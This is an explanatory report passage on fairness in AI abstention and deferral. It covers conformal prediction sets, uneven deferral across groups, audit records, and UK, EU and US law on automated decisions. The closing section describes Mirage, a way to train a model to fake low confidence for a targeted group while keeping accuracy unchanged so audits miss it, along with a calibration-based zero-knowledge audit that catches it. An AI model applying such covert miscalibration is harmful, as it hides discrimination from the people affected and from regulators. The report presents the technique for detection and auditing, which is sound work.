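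| Task | Hit-rate gap, single → separate cutoffs | Gap in average set size | Extra benefit to the most-helped group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 answers | 26% → 51% |
| Biographies | 2.7 → 0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 answers | 12% → 33% |
| Voices | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 answers | 1% → 28% |

(The last column compares how much the sets improved the odds of a correct answer for the most-helped and least-helped groups.)

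Separate cutoffs made hit rates more equal but benefits less equal in all three tasks. To raise the hit rate for a group that is harder for the model to classify, the operator has to make that group's lists longer, and long lists give people little guidance. The easier group gets shorter, more useful lists. With separate cutoffs, participants' odds of correctly judging photographs of older people were 9 percent lower than with no help, though that drop could be due to chance.

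Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing the average size of the sets, or the share of sets with only one answer. They base this on a correlation across the experiments, but one result doesn't fit it. When they tested sets built to control average size across all cases, the sets for biographies were almost exactly the same size for women and men, yet they improved participants' odds 34 percent more on women's biographies.

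A follow-up that used language models in place of people supports the recommendation. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of building sets on four tasks. On every task, smaller gaps in set size tended to go with more equal benefits, and smaller gaps in hit rate with less equal ones. They favour separate cutoffs for groups of answers, such as easy and hard occupations, which requires no information about the person's group.

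The language models matched people on which sets were less fair, but not on how unfair they were. In the voice task, separate cutoffs gave the most-helped group an extra benefit of 79 percent with a language model and 28 percent with people. So the language models' rankings of the methods are more trustworthy than their estimates of how much the methods differ.

If one group's cases are more ambiguous, prediction sets of the same size will contain the right answer less often for that group. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses results from information theory to explain when large sets may be unavoidable.

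#### Equal hit rates and unequal deferral

When there are only two possible answers, a system can send a case to a reviewer whenever the set contains both. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) examines what separate cutoffs do to deferral in this situation, using six datasets and a target hit rate of 90 percent:

| Dataset | Hit-rate gap, single → separate cutoffs | Deferral gap, single → separate cutoffs |
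|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 5.0 → 1.2 points | 5.1 → 12.9 points |
| Bank marketing | 2.0 → 1.1 | 0.0 → 3.0 |
| ACS Income | 0.8 → 0.8 | 3.4 → 5.4 |
| COMPAS | 1.8 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 10.8 |
| Taiwan credit | 1.1 → 1.3 | 3.4 → 7.7 |
| German credit | 3.5 → 5.7 | 6.1 → 24.7 |

Separate cutoffs widened the deferral gap on every dataset and narrowed the hit-rate gap on only two. On COMPAS and the two credit datasets, both gaps widened. Separate cutoffs guarantee each group a minimum hit rate, but a cutoff based on few people can push the hit rate well above that minimum. On the German credit data, where the groups used to set the cutoffs had fewer than 100 people, the system deferred 39 percent of one sex and 14 percent of the other.

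The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, hit rates and deferral rates can't both be equal across groups whose outcome rates differ. An operator can compromise by averaging the single cutoff with each group's own cutoff, but the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

The reviewers were simulated and made random errors. Liu and colleagues object that this separates fairness from the effect of the sets on actual decisions. The simulation still shows how reviewers could make unequal deferral more harmful. When they judged 85 percent of one group and 95 percent of the other correctly, the extra deferrals from separate cutoffs made the gap in final accuracy up to 2.2 times as large.

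### What an audit should record

Changing the cutoffs in these tests did not change the model's best guess about anyone, so an audit that compared only those guesses would have found no difference. To find out who bears the errors, an auditor needs several records for each group:

| Record for each group | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of people, coverage and the reason for each deferral | Who goes to the fallback, and whether the cause is missing data or an ambiguous case |
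| False approvals and false refusals among kept cases | Confident errors, and whether they fall on applicants or the institution |
| The same errors among fallback decisions | Reviewers or default rules that serve one group worse |
| Typical and longest waits, extra proof requested and people who gave up | Burdens that an error rate leaves out |
| Appeals and their results | Errors that people had to correct themselves |
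| Share of cases with no known outcome | How much of the group the error rates leave out |

The organization should also save the model's prediction on deferred cases, even if reviewers never see it. Choe (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, notes that evaluators have lacked a principled way to account for predictions that are missing because a classifier abstained. Without those predictions, an auditor can't tell whether the fallback did better than the model would have. Sending reviewers a small random sample of the cases the model decides itself would help uncover its confident errors.

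Coverage and waiting times are the easiest to measure, because an auditor can calculate them without knowing which decisions were correct. Measuring error rates requires known outcomes and many more people. Suppose the model errs on 5 percent of the cases it keeps from group A and 10 percent of those it keeps from group B. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, an auditor needs about 435 kept cases from each group. If the model keeps only half of B's cases, the auditor needs about 870 people from B, and more if some outcomes are unknown.

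Smaller samples leave a wide range of possible error rates. If an auditor finds two errors in 50 cases from one group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 percent. Publishing that range is better than leaving the group out, since readers may take an omission to mean there was no problem.

Dividing people by combinations of characteristics leaves even less data for each group. The version of COMPAS in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* has 5,388 records in 1,485 subgroups of people with identical characteristics, an average of fewer than four people each. An auditor could pool several years of records, but the model or the reviewers may have changed in that time. Borrowing evidence from larger groups would give a more stable estimate, but it assumes that the small group resembles them, which is what the audit is meant to test.

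## Discrimination law and the misuse of abstention

If an audit shows that a fallback harms one group, an organization can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that its model made no decision. The organization chose the threshold and what happens below it, and discrimination law can apply to both choices. Similarly, the UK's data protection regulator has warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when AI acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

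### A neutral threshold under the Equality Act

The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and with narrow exceptions, a good reason is no defence. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the organization can justify the rule.

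Sargeant and colleagues conclude that an uncertainty threshold is probably not direct discrimination, in what they believe is the first analysis of abstention under these laws. UK courts have generally required a very close match between a criterion and a protected characteristic, as with pregnancy and sex. A model's uncertainty is much more loosely linked to race or sex, because it depends on the quality of the data, conflicting information and how well the model fits.

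Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. In the original loan example, the threshold sends 40 percent of group B and 10 percent of group A to a loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a longer wait and a less consistent decision process are enough to count as a disadvantage. On that view, an applicant might have a claim even if the officer approved the loan. The claim is stronger if the model's uncertainty is due only to poor calibration for the group, since the lender could have corrected the calibration.

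The lender would then have to show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as making fewer wrong decisions about uncertain cases. In the original example, the lender would have to justify making 400 people in group B wait five days to prevent ten errors. In the later example, the defence would fail because the officers were less accurate than the model on group B's cases, so sending them those cases did not serve the aim.

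The lender must also consider less discriminatory alternatives. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting thresholds by group, or showing officers the uncertain prediction with a warning. But a lender that set a different threshold for each race would be treating applicants differently because of race, which could be direct discrimination.

Public bodies have an additional duty to consider equality before they use a system. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias, and nobody had to prove that the software was biased. The duty applies to buying a system as well as using one. Private lenders have no equivalent duty, so a disparity may go unnoticed until an applicant challenges it, and applicants rarely see deferral rates by group.

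### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues prefer an alternative they call selective friction. The reviewer sees all of the model's predictions, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. They consider this easier to justify in court than abstention because the reviewer sees information that abstention would hide, and everyone goes through the same process.

They don't claim that it leads to better decisions. A loan officer might ignore the flag and accept a wrongful refusal. They worry most about cases where the model cautiously predicts that an applicant will repay, but the officer refuses the loan out of prejudice or distrust of the flag. If this happened more often to applicants from group B, the flag would harm the people it was meant to protect.

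Sargeant and colleagues cite a finding that most such overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage, although a few decision-makers outperform the model. They present this as evidence about lenders, but the study, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, was about judges setting bail.

American courts already use a form of selective friction. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the reports carried five written warnings about the tool's limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges much more sceptical, because a judge who has seen a score tends to stay close to it.

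In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, people who saw both the model's prediction and a deferral message were less accurate than people who saw only the message. Showing both is close to selective friction, so the result suggests that selective friction, though easier to defend in court, could also produce more errors. The result may not carry over to loans.

The legal advantage also depends on who decides the confident cases. Sargeant and colleagues assume that a person makes every decision, with or without the model's help. If a lender's model decides confident cases alone, showing the officer a prediction and a flag in the remaining cases still leaves two tracks, and group B still waits more often. To put everyone through the same process, officers would have to review all 11,000 applications in the example instead of 1,400.

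Sargeant and colleagues call for research on whether reviewers override flagged predictions at different rates for different groups, and on whether calibrating models within groups would reduce the disparity. They also recommend that organizations record the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered a flag, and whether the reviewer agreed and why. These records would help researchers compare override rates across groups.

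### Rules on automated decisions

Data protection law often treats a decision differently once a person has reviewed it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Adding a person at the last step doesn't always avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

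In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaching Article 22 and a rule on informing people about automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. Drivers lost their Uber income while suspended. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

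#### The UK's 2025 changes

The UK has relaxed its limits on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organizations can generally make significant decisions automatically unless the decisions use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organizations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

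These safeguards apply only to decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". Under draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions are still fully automated.

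When a lender defers uncertain cases, applicants get all four safeguards under these rules if the model decides alone, but not if an officer properly reviews their case. In the loan example, the reviewed applicants are more likely to receive a wrong decision, yet they have fewer rights to challenge it. They can still bring a discrimination claim.

A default rule could also fall outside the safeguards. According to the draft guidance, a system that simply applies a rule set in advance by a person may not be making a decision. The guidance's example is a business that accepts only certain payment cards. A lender could argue that refusing everyone without a credit score is the same kind of rule. The regulator might disagree, since the guidance also lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect.

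Sargeant and colleagues warn that the UK rules give companies a reason to add a token reviewer. If the reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful, the company no longer has to provide the safeguards, but the reviewer may also introduce bias that the Equality Act prohibits. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator, after speaking with 30 employers, found problems with human involvement in recruitment and concluded that many employers were probably making fully automated decisions.

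The government can issue regulations defining which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The Information Commission replaced the ICO in September 2026. In November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the Commission's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

#### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Organizations using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These requirements cover oversight of the AI system and don't directly test whether a fallback treats one group worse.

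The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment, education and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products, they now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance.

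The same law could make audits easier. It lets organizations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect bias, where this is strictly necessary. Previously, this permission covered only the systems' providers. A bank that bought its model from another company could therefore have a legal basis for checking deferral rates by ethnicity.

#### Explaining a credit refusal in the United States

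Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to request them, whether a person or a model made the decision. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. "The model was uncertain" would probably also be too vague, but a lender could cite a limited credit history if that was the real reason.

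Lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of their decision, which limits how long a review can take. If the application is incomplete, the lender can instead send a notice listing what is missing and setting a reasonable deadline. If the applicant doesn't respond, the lender has no further duty to explain. An applicant who can't find the documents could lose the loan without learning whether they would have qualified.

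### Whether oversight shifts the blame

Many of these rules rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies of this kind and argued that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. As a result, the policies make a flawed system seem safe and let agencies and software companies shift responsibility for its errors to front-line staff.

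In the loan example, an officer can approve or refuse an application but can't change the threshold, collect better data on group B or hire more staff to shorten the queue. If a deferred applicant is wrongly refused, the officer's name is on the decision, even though managers' choices made the error more likely.

Green would place the burden on institutions by requiring an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that any planned human oversight works. The public would also have a say in whether to approve it. The South Wales Police ruling also put responsibility on the institution, since the force had a duty to investigate its software whatever its officers did with the results.

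One reply to Green is that human review lets people challenge a decision, even if reviewers often miss errors. The UK regulator describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An applicant who contests a refusal can supply information that neither the model nor the first reviewer had, such as proof that a recorded debt belongs to someone else.

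That is a good reason to keep a right of review, but it doesn't address Green's point about who should be responsible. A successful challenge corrects one decision but leaves the threshold unchanged for the next applicant. To bring one, people must know about the error and have the time and documents to contest it. Applicants should also be able to challenge human decisions, since a deferred applicant may need review more than someone whose case the model decided.

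### Making a model look uncertain on purpose

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest institution could fake a model's uncertainty. A lender that wanted to avoid a certain group could make its model report low confidence for the group's members, then send them through a slow review or demand so much paperwork that many give up. Regulators might notice if the lender refused these applicants openly, but this way it would record few refusals and appear cautious.

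Researchers demonstrated this with a technique called Mirage. They trained a model normally on most people, but for a chosen group they trained it to spread its confidence almost evenly between the possible answers while still slightly favouring the right one. Its predictions stayed as accurate as before, but its confidence in the group's cases fell low enough to trigger abstention.

Sargeant and colleagues' reason for treating a threshold as neutral would not apply if a lender lowered the model's confidence because of applicants' race. Sending those applicants to review would probably be direct discrimination, which the lender could not justify, though it would be hard to prove.

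An audit of accuracy would miss the manipulation:

| What the model predicts | Targeted group | Accuracy for that group, before → after | Overall calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with credit scores below 600 who want a home improvement loan | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.9 → 2.9 points |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 76.3% → 76.3% | 1.1 → 2.3 points |
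| Age from a photograph | White males | 61.7% → 61.8% | 6.7 → 17.3 points |

The last column suggests a better test. If a model states 60 percent confidence in 100 predictions and 90 of them are correct, its confidence scores understate its accuracy, and an auditor should ask why. Rabanser and colleagues propose sorting predictions into bands by stated confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy. In the bands where Mirage had placed the targeted groups, the gap was 11 points for loans, 9 for incomes and 33 for photographs.

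#### Proving the result without revealing the model

A dishonest lender could give the auditor false confidence scores, and an honest one might not want to hand over its model. The proposed audit addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to a model that it can't secretly change during the audit. The auditor supplies cases with known answers, and the lender proves that its scores for these cases came from that model and that the calibration gap in every band is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

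The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For the much larger photograph model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds per case. At that rate, 1,000 photographs would take almost four days and require the two sides to exchange more than a terabyte of data.

The audit's main weakness is that the auditor needs enough cases from the targeted group. Only about 2 percent of the loan data came from the group in the table, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 22 of its members. The manipulation became much harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from the auditor's data. An auditor who doesn't know which group to look for could easily miss the manipulation.

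The limit on calibration error is also hard to choose. The manipulated loan model had an overall error of 2.9 points, less than half that of the photograph model before any manipulation. A single limit could therefore pass the manipulated loan model and fail the unmanipulated photograph model. Checking each band separately helps, but an institution can use a milder version of Mirage that is harder to detect, although it separates the targeted group less reliably. Models can also be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but does not prove intent.

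Even a perfect calibration check would not detect every misuse of abstention. A lender whose model's predictions for a group really are uncertain could pass the check and still drive away applicants from that group by never collecting better data and making the review needlessly difficult. An auditor would have to examine the fallback process to detect this.
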